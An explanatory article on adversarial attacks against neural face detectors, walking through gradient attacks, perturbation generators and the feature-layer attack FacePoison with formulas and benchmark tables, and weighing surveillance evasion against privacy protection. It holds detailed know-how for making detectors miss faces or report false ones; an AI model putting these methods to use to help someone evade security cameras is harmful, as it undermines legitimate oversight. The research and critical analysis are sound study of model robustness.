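# Adversarial attacks on face detectors and what they mean for biometric and surveillance systems

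## What a face detector does and how it can be attacked

A face detector is a program that locates the faces in an image and outputs a box and a confidence score for each one. Other software then identifies, verifies or tracks the people in the boxes. *Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists video surveillance, entry control, unstaffed shops and payment authorisation among the uses. Early detectors relied on visual features that engineers designed by hand. Neural networks that learn their own features have since replaced them, but an attacker can compute small changes to an image that make these networks fail. An attacked detector may miss a face that any person could see, or report faces on an empty wall. People can use these attacks to evade surveillance cameras or to keep companies from collecting pictures of their faces.

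### One image on its way to a match

*The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (2020), a survey of the field, divides face recognition into detection, alignment and representation. The detector draws a box around the face in a camera frame. Alignment software then uses the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, which some detectors supply along with the box, to turn and scale the face to a standard view and crop it to a fixed size. A second neural network converts the crop into a list of numbers, and the system compares that list with lists it computed earlier from known faces. The software that does this converting and comparing is the face matcher. In verification it compares the new face with one stored face, for example to check that a badge belongs to the person using it, and in identification it searches a whole gallery.

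The matcher receives only the face crops that the detector produces, not the full frame. If the detector misses a face, even an accurate matcher cannot identify it.

A badly placed box does milder harm, which two groups have measured. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *RetinaFace*, replaced MTCNN, the older detector used with the matcher ArcFace, with their own. They kept the matcher's network design and training objective the same. On the IJB-C verification test set, the share of genuine pairs that the system accepted rose from 88.29% to 89.59%, at a setting that lets through one impostor pair in a million. On a set that pairs frontal views with profiles, accuracy rose from 98.37% to 99.49%. They had also re-cropped the matcher's training images with the new detector, so part of the gain may come from better training. Qi, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *YOLO5Face*, similarly replaced RetinaFace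 with their own detector. With their medium-sized model and the same detector training data, the rate at which the system rejected genuine pairs fell only from 0.1065 to 0.1056. These comparisons between working detectors show that even small placement errors affect the matcher, but they don't measure what happens when the detector fails outright.

### Inside a detector

The face detector S3FD has a design simple enough to follow from end to end. In *S³FD*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) started with VGG16, a network that classifies photographs, then replaced its classification layers with additional layers. The resulting network is the backbone, the general-purpose part of the detector that turns pixels into features. Each layer outputs a grid of numbers describing the image, and the grids become coarser and more abstract with depth.

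Six of these feature layers feed the detection head, the last part of the detector. For an input of 640 by 640 pixels, the finest layer is a grid of 160 by 160 cells, one for every 4 pixels in each direction. The coarsest is a grid of 5 by 5, with a cell for every 128 pixels. The finer grids are used to detect smaller faces. Zhang and colleagues checked this by removing layers one at a time and testing on WIDER FACE, the field's standard benchmark. Without the finest layer, average precision (a score explained below) fell by 24.7 percentage points on the hard images, where most faces are small, and rose by 0.3 on the easy ones. Without the third layer, it fell by 25.8 points on the easy images.

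Every cell of every grid comes with a preset square on the image, which the literature calls an anchor. The squares run from 16 pixels wide on the finest grid to 512 on the coarsest. Together they are the candidate boxes, and their number follows from the grid sizes:

$$160^2 + 80^2 + 40^2 + 20^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 = 34{,}125$$

For each candidate, the detection head outputs a score for "face", a score for "background", and four numbers that shift and resize the square to fit the face. Over 99.8% of the candidates are background.

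Finally, S3FD discards every box that scores below 0.05 and keeps the 400 highest-scoring of the rest. A single face usually produces several overlapping boxes, so S3FD then merges them using non-maximum suppression. It takes the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring remaining box. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the limit here is 0.3. S3FD outputs at most 200 boxes. A threshold of 0.05 suits benchmarks, where weak guesses do little harm, but an application would normally set a stricter one. Deng and colleagues used 0.5 when they ran RetinaFace on a crowd selfie and found about 900 of a reported 1,151 people.

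S3FD is a single-stage detector, which means it scores all its candidates in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine each one.

The single-stage detectors S3FD, PyramidBox, DSFD, RetinaFace and YOLO5Face recur in the research on attacks, largely because *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack FacePoison on all five. PyramidBox (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2018) has the same extended VGG16 backbone as S3FD and learns in training from the head and body around each face, which helps it detect blurred or half-hidden faces. DSFD (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) also uses that backbone and computes a second, enriched set of feature grids from the first. RetinaFace and YOLO5Face follow other designs, and both output five landmarks with each box: the eye centres, the tip of the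 nose and the corners of the mouth.

| Detector | Backbone in the FacePoison tests | Backbones its designers used |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | MobileNet-0.25 | ResNet-152 (heavy version), MobileNet-0.25 (light version) |
| YOLO5Face | ShuffleNetV2 | CSPNet (larger versions), ShuffleNetV2 (smallest versions) |
| PyramidBox | VGG16 | VGG16 |
| S3FD | VGG16 | VGG16 |
| DSFD | VGG16 | VGG16, several ResNets and others; ResNet-152 in its leading versions |

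The middle column matters for interpreting any result on these detectors, because three of the five share a backbone and the other two ran in their light versions. Light and heavy versions of a detector can differ widely in size and accuracy. The heavy RetinaFace is 262 megabytes and reaches an average precision of 91.8% on the hard images of WIDER FACE, while the light one is a single megabyte and reaches 78.2%. An attack that works on the light version may therefore not work on the heavy one.

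### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model fail. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount, called the distortion bound and written ε (epsilon). Attacks on ordinary image classifiers often set ε to 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Zhu and colleagues set it to 8, about 3% of the range, because people are quick to notice distortion in a face.

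This kind of perturbation requires the attacker to edit the image file, which someone walking past a camera cannot do. That person can instead print and wear an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one area. Its pixels can take any value because the patch has to be small but does not have to be invisible.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the means of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's design and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while a black-box attacker has neither. Papers differ slightly on what else a black-box attacker can access. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (Bose and Aarabi, 2018) gives the attacker access to the model's output. Ma and colleagues consider commercial products, whose training data and processing before and after the network are also secret. Some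 attacks fall between white-box and black-box. For example, Bose and Aarabi trained a second network to produce perturbations, which required access to the detector only during that network's training.

Most black-box attacks rely on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one detector also works on another. The attacker develops the attack on a detector whose weights are public and hopes that it will work on the target.

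### Two gradient attacks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights so that a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, goes down. An attacker can run the same machinery with the roles exchanged, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels so that the loss goes up. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big), \qquad \lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

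Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is the correct answer for it, $x^{adv}$ is the attacked image and $\mathcal{L}(x,y)$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each rate, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The condition on the right is the distortion bound, where the norm with the subscript ∞ is the largest change to any single value. The attacker then clips the result to the range from 0 to 255.

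With $\alpha = \epsilon = 8$, a pixel value of 120 becomes 128 if its gradient is positive and 112 if it is negative, however small the gradient is. Changes too small to notice can have a large effect because their effects add up across the image. To a first approximation, the loss rises by $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, and a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has over 1.2 million values. Random noise is not aligned with the gradient, so its effects mostly cancel. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise to their test images, no detector's F1 score (defined below) changed by more than 0.3 points out of 100.

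Some papers, such as Bose and Aarabi's, write the formula with a minus sign. The plus sign is right when $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer, which the attacker wants to raise, and the minus sign is right for an objective the attacker wants to lower, such as the distance to a chosen wrong answer. Bose and Aarabi's explanation in words matches the plus sign.

One large step trusts a gradient that is exact only at the starting image. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) takes several steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

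$$x^{adv}_0 = x, \qquad x^{adv}_{t+1} = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{adv}_t, y)\big)$$

The subscript $t$ counts the steps, up to $T$. One way to stay within the bound is to set $\alpha = \epsilon / T$, so that even a pixel pushed the same way at every step ends exactly at the limit. With $\epsilon = 8$ and ten steps, each step moves a value by 0.8. The other way is to take full steps of size $\epsilon$ and clip after each one. BIM takes more computation than FGSM and tends to find a stronger perturbation.

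### Why a detector is the harder target

Both formulas come from work on classifiers, which give one answer per image, so the attacker has only that answer to change. A detector gives thousands of answers, and several of them concern the same face. Normally, the merging step keeps the best-scoring box on a face and deletes its neighbours. If a perturbation lowers that box's score enough, the neighbours survive, and the system still finds the face if any of them scores above the threshold. This redundancy is partly deliberate. The S3FD detector uses a modified training procedure that matches each face to more candidates, in order to miss fewer small faces.

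To hide a face, an attacker must make the detector reject every candidate box that covers it. Bose and Aarabi therefore designed their attack on a Faster R-CNN face detector to penalize each region that the detector still scored as a face. They tested it on 600 cropped photographs from the 300-W dataset. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the detector found 597 faces in the clean images and 3 in the attacked ones. At 0.5, which accepts less confident detections, it found 8 faces in the attacked images, and at 0.99 it found none. The attack can clearly be done, at least with white-box access during preparation and one prominent face per picture. A crowd scene would give the attacker many more boxes to suppress.

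An attacker can also make the detector report false faces. Nearly all of S3FD's 34,125 candidates lie on background, and each one whose score the attacker can raise above the threshold may add a box to the output. If 1% of them cross it, the detector produces about 340 false boxes before merging. An attack can therefore hide few faces and still ruin the output, so it is important to know which of these effects a reported result measures.

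### Four scores, and a trap in one of them

Evaluators compare the detector's boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. A reported box commonly counts as correct if it overlaps a real face by at least 0.5 on the measure described earlier. Write TP for the number of correct boxes, FP for false boxes and FN for real faces without a box. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

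Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that contain real faces. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is closer to the lower one.

Average precision, the usual benchmark score, also takes confidence scores into account. The evaluator sorts all boxes from most to least confident, calculates precision and recall at each possible cut-off, and takes the area under the resulting curve.

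Now consider an image with one real face, for which an attacked detector returns 500 boxes. One is on the face and 499 are on the background. Recall is 1, because the detector found the only face there was. Precision is 1/500, or 0.002. F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.002 \times 1}{0.002 + 1} \approx 0.004$$

A detector that returned nothing would have a recall of 0 and, by convention, an F1 of 0. On the percentage scale that papers use, the F1 scores in the two cases are 0.4 and 0.0. A near-zero F1 therefore does not prove that the detector missed the face.

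Some real detectors can return as many boxes as the 500 in this example. DSFD as published keeps up to 750 per image. S3FD keeps 200, and one correct box among 199 false ones still gives an F1 of only about 0.01. Average precision is not a reliable measure here either, because it depends on how the boxes are ranked by confidence. If the box on the real face ranks first of the 500, average precision is 1, and if it ranks last, average precision is 0.002.

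Zhu and colleagues chose F1 because they want to spoil the face collections that people harvest automatically to make deepfakes, and false faces damage such a collection whether or not the real one is in it. They note that recall can stay at 1 while surplus boxes lower precision. For a watchlist camera, there is a large difference between sending the matcher the wanted person's face along with 499 scraps of background and sending it nothing. Readers can distinguish these outcomes only if recall is reported separately.

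### Attacks on other parts of the system

Two other kinds of attack are easy to confuse with attacks on the detector. In an attack on the matcher, the detector still puts the box in the right place, but the numbers computed from the crop are wrong, so the system fails to recognise the person or mistakes her for somebody else. In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a photograph of another person or wears a mask of that person's face. The detector makes no mistake when it finds this face, because its job is to find faces, whether or not they are live. For example, when Zhang and colleagues added missing labels to a benchmark on which they tested S3FD, they counted the faces of statues. Separate software has to distinguish a live face from a picture of one.

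A printed patch on the cheeks is an attack on the detector if it stops the detector from returning a box, even though, like a mask, it is a physical object in front of the camera. A defence that checks whether a detected face belongs to a live person would then have no face to check.

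## How an attack on the feature layers works

The earliest attacks on face detectors targeted the output, changing an image until the detector's confidence scores came out wrong. FacePoison instead disturbs the feature layers, from which the detection head computes those scores. Researchers switched to the feature layers because output-level attacks tended to work only on the detector they were computed for.

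### A network that produces the perturbation

Bose and Aarabi cut the number of faces that a Faster R-CNN detector found from 597 to 3 without calculating a new gradient for each photograph. They trained a second neural network, the generator, which takes a photograph as input and outputs a perturbation to add to it. In training, the altered photograph went through the face detector, whose weights stayed fixed, and the detector's scores determined how the generator's weights changed. The generator's loss was

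$$\mathcal{L}_G = \lVert x - x^{adv} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; Z_j^{face} - Z_j^{background}\big)$$

The term on the left is the sum of the squared pixel changes, which keeps the perturbation small. The sum on the right runs over the $N$ regions that the detector proposes as possible faces. $Z_j^{face}$ and $Z_j^{background}$ are the raw scores for region $j$, before the detector converts them to probabilities. A region that scores 4 as a face and 1 as background adds 3 to the sum. Once the generator has pushed a region's face score down to its background score, that region adds nothing, and further training focuses on the regions that still score higher as faces.

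The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. At 0.0001, Bose and Aarabi got almost unchanged images that did not fool the detector, and at 10 they got perturbations that people could easily see. Their printed formula has the two scores in the opposite order. Minimising it would make regions look more like faces, so the order here follows their description of the term as a penalty for each region still detected as a face.

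The generator is fast because a new photograph needs only one pass through it. It processed 1,000 images in 1.21 seconds, against 2.21 seconds for FGSM and more than 6,300 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimisation method on which Bose and Aarabi modelled their penalty. But its perturbations have little effect on other kinds of detector. In *Face Poison*, Li, Zhou and Lyu (2023) tested Bose and Aarabi's method with its default settings on six detectors, none of them a Faster R-CNN. On WIDER FACE, F1 fell by 1.2 to 6.6 points.

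### Missing real faces and inventing false ones

Bose and Aarabi's loss contains no reward for false boxes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) added one, in a paper with the same main title, *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, that Zhu and colleagues later used for theirs. They went back to calculating a perturbation separately for each image. Their method first sorts the detector's candidate boxes into those that overlap a detected face by at least 0.3 and those that lie on background. It then looks for the perturbation $z$ that maximises

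$$\sum_{j \in \text{face}} \log(1-\tilde{c}_j) \; + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} \log \tilde{c}_j, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

where $\tilde{c}_j$ is the confidence score of candidate $j$ in the attacked image. The sum over face candidates is largest when their scores are near 0, and the sum over background candidates is largest when theirs are near 1. Background candidates are so numerous that only the highest-scoring ones enter the sum. The bound here limits the perturbation's total size across the image, not the change to each pixel. Candidates shift as the image changes, so Li, Yang and colleagues ran the detector again after each update. An image took 4.69 seconds on average.

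They measured the damage with their own score, the number of correct boxes minus the number of false ones, divided by the number of real faces. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that returns nothing scores 0. A negative score means false boxes outnumber correct ones. For comparison, they adapted SSOD, an output-level attack on general object detectors that only lowers the detector's scores for correct boxes. The test used 909 images from WIDER FACE and excluded very small, heavily hidden or unusually turned faces.

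| Detector and backbone | Clean images | SSOD | Attack by Li, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | 0.81 | −0.06 | −4.89 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet101 | 0.82 | −0.21 | −7.98 |
| PyramidBox, ResNet50 | 0.92 | −0.74 | −19.18 |
| S3FD, VGG16 | 0.88 | −0.53 | −9.40 |

The score of −19.18 means that PyramidBox returned 19 or 20 false boxes for every real face. SSOD brought the scores to slightly below zero, which fits an attack that mostly removes boxes. The new attack clearly adds many false boxes, and it seems to suppress real faces too. On the Faster R-CNN with VGG16, average precision fell from 99.7% to 4.2%. Low-confidence false boxes alone could not have done that, so the detector either missed the real faces or ranked false boxes above them.

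These are white-box results. When Li, Yang and colleagues tried the perturbations on the other detectors in the table, most of the effect disappeared. With a perturbation computed on PyramidBox, for example, the other three detectors still scored 0.71 to 0.78. The team therefore built two more versions of the attack for attackers who know less about the target detector.

In the gray-box version, the attacker knows the backbone's design but not the target's weights. The method adds a little random noise to the gradient at every step so that the perturbation doesn't fit one set of weights too closely. To test this, both Faster R-CNN detectors were trained again on a larger set of faces and attacked with perturbations computed on the originals. The score fell from 0.84 to −2.11 with the VGG16 backbone and from 0.91 to −1.85 with ResNet101. Perturbations computed on the other backbone left the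 scores at 0.78 and 0.72. The paper doesn't report the same test without the added noise, so it's hard to know how much the noise contributed.

In the black-box version, the attacker knows only that the target is a neural network. The method adds up the objectives for all four detectors in the table and looks for one perturbation that works on all of them. On three detectors not used in the calculation, the scores fell from between 0.87 and 0.94 to between −0.26 and −1.72. The perturbation was easier to see than in the white-box tests. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the attacked images scored 0.91, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 in those tests. The three new detectors also had some similarity to the original four, since two had ResNet50 as a backbone, like the PyramidBox in the table, and the third had VGG16.

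### Why attack the features

That overlap is common among face detectors. Li, Yang and colleagues looked at 29 methods on the WIDER FACE leaderboard and found that the best results came from a group of 23, all built on VGG or ResNet. Their cross-tests also contain a hint that a shared backbone matters. A perturbation computed on S3FD lowered the score of the Faster R-CNN with the same VGG16 backbone from 0.81 to 0.02, but that of the Faster R-CNN with ResNet101 only from 0.82 to 0.58. The pattern is much weaker in the opposite direction, where a perturbation computed on the VGG16 Faster R-CNN roughly halved the scores of both S3FD and the ResNet101 detector.

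In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) partly targeted the features of general object detectors to stop them from recognising a stop sign at varying distances and angles. Their loss lowered the detector's scores for the sign, as an output-level attack does, and also rewarded any difference between the clean and the attacked sign in selected hidden layers. They credited the hidden-layer term with a 7% gain in the distance and angle at which the attack worked.

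FacePoison attacks a detector's features and does not use its output scores. Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for this. First, detection heads vary widely, but detectors share a small set of backbones, so one attack procedure can work on many detectors. Second, features hold the information that determines the result, so disturbing them disturbs the result. Third, a model's final outputs are often too specific to its architecture, while its features are more general, so an attack on features should transfer better to other models.

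The argument from the short list of backbones is sound for detectors that use those backbones, but it does not cover older detectors with hand-designed features, such as one in the software library Dlib. Zhu and colleagues say that their method has difficulty affecting these older detectors. The transfer argument is a prediction that needs its own tests between detectors. The argument about information is weaker, because an output-level attack also disturbs the features, since changed pixels can affect the output only through the backbone.

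Li, Zhou and Lyu compared the two approaches in their first version of FacePoison. SSOD, which attacked the outputs of six detectors, left F1 between 6.2% and 12.5%. The iterative methods BIM and MIM (a variant of BIM explained below), applied to the features, left it between 6.3% and 20.4%. FacePoison's own loss, also applied to the features, left it between 0.0% and 3.1%. Moving to the feature layers made the attack stronger here only when combined with a better choice of which features to change and in which direction.

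### The loss and the importance map

Write $h_i$ for the features that layer $i$ computes from the clean image and $h_i'$ for those it computes from the attacked image. Each is a long list of numbers. Zhu and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x^{adv}, x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \, (M_i \cdot h_i')$$

$M_i$ is the importance map, which holds one number for every feature in the layer. The dot product multiplies each feature by its number in the map and adds up the results. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much each layer contributes to the sum and is largest for the deepest layer. Minimising the sum lowers features whose map value is positive and raises those whose map value is negative.

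This formula contains no box, confidence score or face label, so the attacker needs the weights of the detector's backbone but can ignore the detection head. Unlike Li, Yang and colleagues, the attacker cannot choose between hiding real faces and creating false ones, because the result depends on how the head processes the disturbed features.

The map has to show which features matter for finding faces. An obvious way to build one is to take the gradient of the detector's training loss with respect to each feature, but detectors have different training losses, and the attack would again need a separate design for each. Zhu and colleagues replace the training loss with the cosine similarity between the clean and the disturbed features in the deepest layer they attack, layer $K$:

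$$\cos(h_K, h_K') = \frac{h_K \cdot h_K'}{\lVert h_K \rVert \, \lVert h_K' \rVert}, \qquad M_i = \frac{\partial \cos(h_K, h_K')}{\partial h_i'}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their magnitudes, and falls as the angle between them grows. The attack uses the deepest layer because its features contain the most information about what is in the picture. A positive value in the map means that increasing that feature would make the deep features more like the clean ones, so the attack decreases it. For earlier layers, the method passes the gradient back through the layers in between, as training does.

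There is a catch in this definition. For the deepest layer, the gradient works out as

$$M_K = \frac{1}{\lVert h_K' \rVert}\left(\frac{h_K}{\lVert h_K \rVert} - \cos(h_K, h_K')\,\frac{h_K'}{\lVert h_K' \rVert}\right)$$

If the two sets of features are equal, the cosine is 1, the two terms in the brackets cancel, and every value in the map is zero. This is because the similarity is at its maximum, where the function is flat. An iterative attack such as BIM starts from the clean image, where the two sets of features are equal, so its first map would be all zeros and the attack would have no direction in which to change the image.

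Random masking keeps the gradient from being zero, because the features of a masked image differ from the clean features. The method sets randomly chosen pixels of the input image to zero, passes the masked image through the backbone, and calculates the map from the resulting features. It then repeats this with new masks, averages the maps and normalises the result.

Zhu and colleagues give a different reason for the masking, which is to reduce noise from one model's architecture. The technique comes from an attack on image classifiers that Wang, Guo and colleagues described in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They observed that a single gradient map is noisy and often has large values where there is no object. Averaging the maps over randomly masked copies of the image should largely cancel the noise specific to one network, because that noise changes from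 mask to mask, while features that respond to the object should stay important. Wang, Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the classifier's score for the correct label, which is not zero on a clean image, so their method needed masking only to reduce noise.

### An example with two features

Suppose the deepest layer has just two features. The clean image gives (3, 1), and a masked copy gives (1, 1). Masking has weakened the first feature and left the second as it was. The cosine similarity is

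$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \times \sqrt{1^2+1^2}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{2}} \approx 0.894$$

and the formula for the gradient gives

$$M \approx \frac{1}{1.414}\Big[(0.949,\ 0.316) - 0.894 \times (0.707,\ 0.707)\Big] \approx (+0.22,\ -0.22)$$

Raising the first feature would turn the masked features back towards the clean ones, and raising the second would turn them further away. For this layer, the attack minimises $0.22\,h_1' - 0.22\,h_2'$, so it lowers the first feature and raises the second.

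On the clean features (3, 1), the loss is about 0.45. If the attacker finds pixel changes that move the features to (2, 2), the loss falls to 0 and the similarity to the clean features falls from 1 to 0.89. At (1, 3), the reverse of the clean features, the loss is about −0.45 and the similarity is 0.6. A detection head that learned to recognise a face by a strong first feature and a weak second one would probably score this as something else.

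Zhu and colleagues say that minimising the loss weakens important features and strengthens unimportant ones, but the example suggests a slightly different reading. The second feature's map value is negative but as large as the first's, and the feature matters just as much to the outcome. An unimportant feature has a value near zero, so changing it does little to lower the loss.

### From the features to the pixels

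An attacker can change features only by changing pixels. The method calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and changes each pixel in the direction that lowers the loss, within the distortion bound of 8. Zhu and colleagues tried five update rules, all with the feature-layer loss. BIM is the simplest. MIM adds momentum, so each step follows a running total of earlier gradients as well as the current one. NIM also uses momentum but calculates the gradient at the point where the running total is leading. DIM randomly transforms the image before each gradient calculation so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact version of the image. Their fullest version, Ada-DIM++, adds random changes to the image's frequency content and averages several gradients.

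They tested all five on WIDER FACE in the white-box setting. The table gives F1 in per cent.

| | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face | PyramidBox | S3FD | DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.0 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| Random noise | 93.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| BIM | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| MIM | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| NIM | 1.6 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| DIM | 9.7 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 41.2 |
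| Ada-DIM++ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Ada-DIM++ reduces F1 from between 94.0% and 98.7% to between 0.3% and 5.0%, while random noise barely changes it. Plain BIM does as well or better, with an average F1 of 1.0% against 2.0% for Ada-DIM++. This is unsurprising in a white-box test, because random transformations make a perturbation depend less on exact conditions, and an attacker who has the target's weights can rely on those conditions. DIM on its own did much worse on S3FD and DSFD. The additions in Ada-DIM++ are useful only if they help on processed images or against detectors that the attacker does not have.

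### What the low scores can mean

DSFD's F1 score of 5.0% is ambiguous because F1 combines missed faces and false boxes. A detector gets this score if it finds one face in 39 and returns no false boxes, or if it finds every face but adds 38 false boxes for each.

Zhu and colleagues report a complete loss of boxes for only one detector, YOLO5Face. When they used the attacked detectors to collect faces for training deepfake models, YOLO5Face returned no boxes, so the software had nothing to crop and produced blank images. For RetinaFace, PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD, they give neither recall nor the number of boxes. Li, Yang and colleagues measured a very large number of boxes on PyramidBox and S3FD, but this can't show how FacePoison affects the number of boxes, because they designed their attack to produce false ones and FacePoison's loss has no such term. FacePoison reliably spoils the output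 of these four detectors, but the published scores don't show how many faces it hides.

### How much each layer contributes

FacePoison attacks three backbone layers together. Zhu and colleagues also ran Ada-DIM++ on each of the three separately, again measuring F1 as a percentage on WIDER FACE.

| Layers attacked | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face | PyramidBox | S3FD | DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest only | 61.9 | 57.2 | 87.2 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
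| Middle only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15.7 | 67.2 | 84.8 |
| Deepest only | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| All three | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The paper concludes that attacking all three layers works best, but attacking the deepest layer alone is nearly as effective. On four of the detectors, adding the other two layers changes F1 by no more than half a point, and on S3FD it makes the attack very slightly weaker. Adding them helps noticeably only on DSFD, where F1 falls from 9.1% to 5.0%. Attacking the shallowest layer alone has no effect on S3FD or DSFD.

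Attacking the deepest of the three layers is enough, even though a detector such as S3FD finds small faces using finer grids earlier in the network. Pixel changes have to pass through the earlier layers to reach the deepest one, and can disturb them on the way, whereas a change to shallow features may fade before it gets any deeper. The importance map probably adds to the difference because it measures similarity in the deepest layer. For a shallow layer, it is only an estimate, carried back through many steps, of what would happen later in the network.

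The weakness of attacks on the shallow layers may depend on the loss. The 2023 version of FacePoison had an additional loss term that pushed the features of every attacked layer directly away from their clean values. Li, Zhou and Lyu tested that version on the same three PyramidBox layers as the later one. Attacking the shallowest layer alone reduced F1 to 10.2%, compared with 87.2% in the later test. Attacking the middle layer alone reduced it to 5.8%, compared with 15.7%. The update rule also changed between the versions, so the missing term may not account for the whole difference. In both versions, though, attacking the deepest layer alone reduced PyramidBox's F1 to below 1%.

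### Carrying a perturbation through a video

A perturbation works best on the image it was computed for, and a video has thousands of frames. Zhu and colleagues measured how quickly a perturbation loses its effect on 30 Celeb-DF videos of three people, treating the boxes that each detector drew on the clean frames as correct. When they computed a new perturbation for every frame, F1 averaged 5.5% across the five detectors. When they computed one for the first frame only and added it unchanged to the rest, the attack weakened and F1 rose to 39.9%, even though the people in these videos move very little.

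Their compromise, VideoFacePoison, moves the perturbation with the face. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture has moved between frames, calculated forwards and backwards in time and averaged. After a certain number of frames, it computes a new perturbation and starts again. This gave an average F1 of 34.5%, only a modest improvement on leaving the perturbation where it was. On YOLO5Face it weakened the attack, with an F1 of 59.0% against 28.1% for the unmoved perturbation. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this detector's way of combining features from several scales requires a more exact perturbation than optical flow can provide.

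## Three views of what the weakness means

Researchers disagree about what these attacks mean, even when they agree on how the attacks work. Some see a security defect that lets a wanted person pass a camera unnoticed. Others see protection for people who never agreed to have software collect their faces. Sceptics doubt that the attacks matter much outside a laboratory. A researcher can hold more than one of these views. Ma and colleagues, for example, name both evading surveillance and protecting privacy as uses of attacks like theirs.

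### A defect in a security system

A watchlist camera flags a wanted person only if the detector finds the face and the matcher then recognises it. If the detector finds 98% of wanted people's faces and the matcher recognises 95% of those, the system flags about 93% of wanted people (0.98 × 0.95). If a patch cuts detection to 10%, the system flags 9.5%, and even a perfect matcher could not raise that above 10%.

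Ma and colleagues are most concerned about video surveillance and criminal investigation, but they also point out that much other software needs a working face detector, including programs that analyse expressions or track people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, transport hubs installed face recognition, which also depends on a detector, to register visitors and monitor their temperatures.

Some systems raise a "no face alarm" when the camera image contains no detectable face, so an attacker has to stay detectable and fool the matcher instead. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (2023), Singh, Kakizaki and Araki of the technology company NEC point out that surveillance systems mostly lack this alarm, because they don't require people to present their faces properly. Without the alarm, an attacker can beat the system by fooling either the detector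 or the matcher. They argue that earlier research gave a poor picture of the risk to the whole system because it attacked one part at a time. Their own attacks fool the detector and the matcher together.

The lack of an alarm matters because when a detector misses a face, the system produces nothing to review, and the operator's screen looks the same as when nobody is there. Even a low-confidence match produces a score that somebody can review. This problem is limited to attacks that hide faces, since an operator could easily notice a detector that suddenly reports hundreds of false ones.

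The artist Adam Harvey, who designs camouflage against face detection, makes a similar point in *CV Dazzle*. For years the security industry relied on one detector, the Viola-Jones algorithm, which he calls "a single point of failure" because breaking it broke every step that came after it. Today's detectors are more varied, but they still share a handful of backbones, so an attack that works on a common backbone could bring back a weaker form of the same problem.

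### Cover for the people in the picture

Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. The Viola-Jones detector finds faces by their typical pattern of light and dark areas, such as dark eye regions on either side of a lighter nose bridge. CV Dazzle uses makeup and hair to disturb or reverse that pattern. Harvey reports results for five looks against four versions of the detector in the software library OpenCV. Four looks blocked every version, and the fifth failed only against the version for faces in profile. The tests used still photographs with passport-style lighting and poses.

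His motive was privacy. He wanted people to stay visible to each other but become less visible to machines, which can watch from a distance and on a much larger scale than a human can. Other designers had the same aim. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes Incognito, a mask by the Polish designer Ewa Nowak, and Reflectacles, glasses that reflect or block the infrared light of security cameras.

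FacePoison protects published pictures rather than people in the street. Zhu and colleagues imagine a user who can alter photos before uploading them but has no control over what happens afterwards. The threat is a face-swap deepfake, which puts one person's face into a picture or video of somebody else. Face-swap software normally uses a face detector to crop the faces it needs, both to train a model and to make a fake with it. If the detector fails, the software gets crops of background or no crops at all.

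Zhu and colleagues tested this on eleven face-swap models. They measured the damage with SSIM, a score of structural similarity between two images, where 100% means identical. They presumably compared each fake with the one the same model makes from clean pictures, since random noise left some scores close to 100%.

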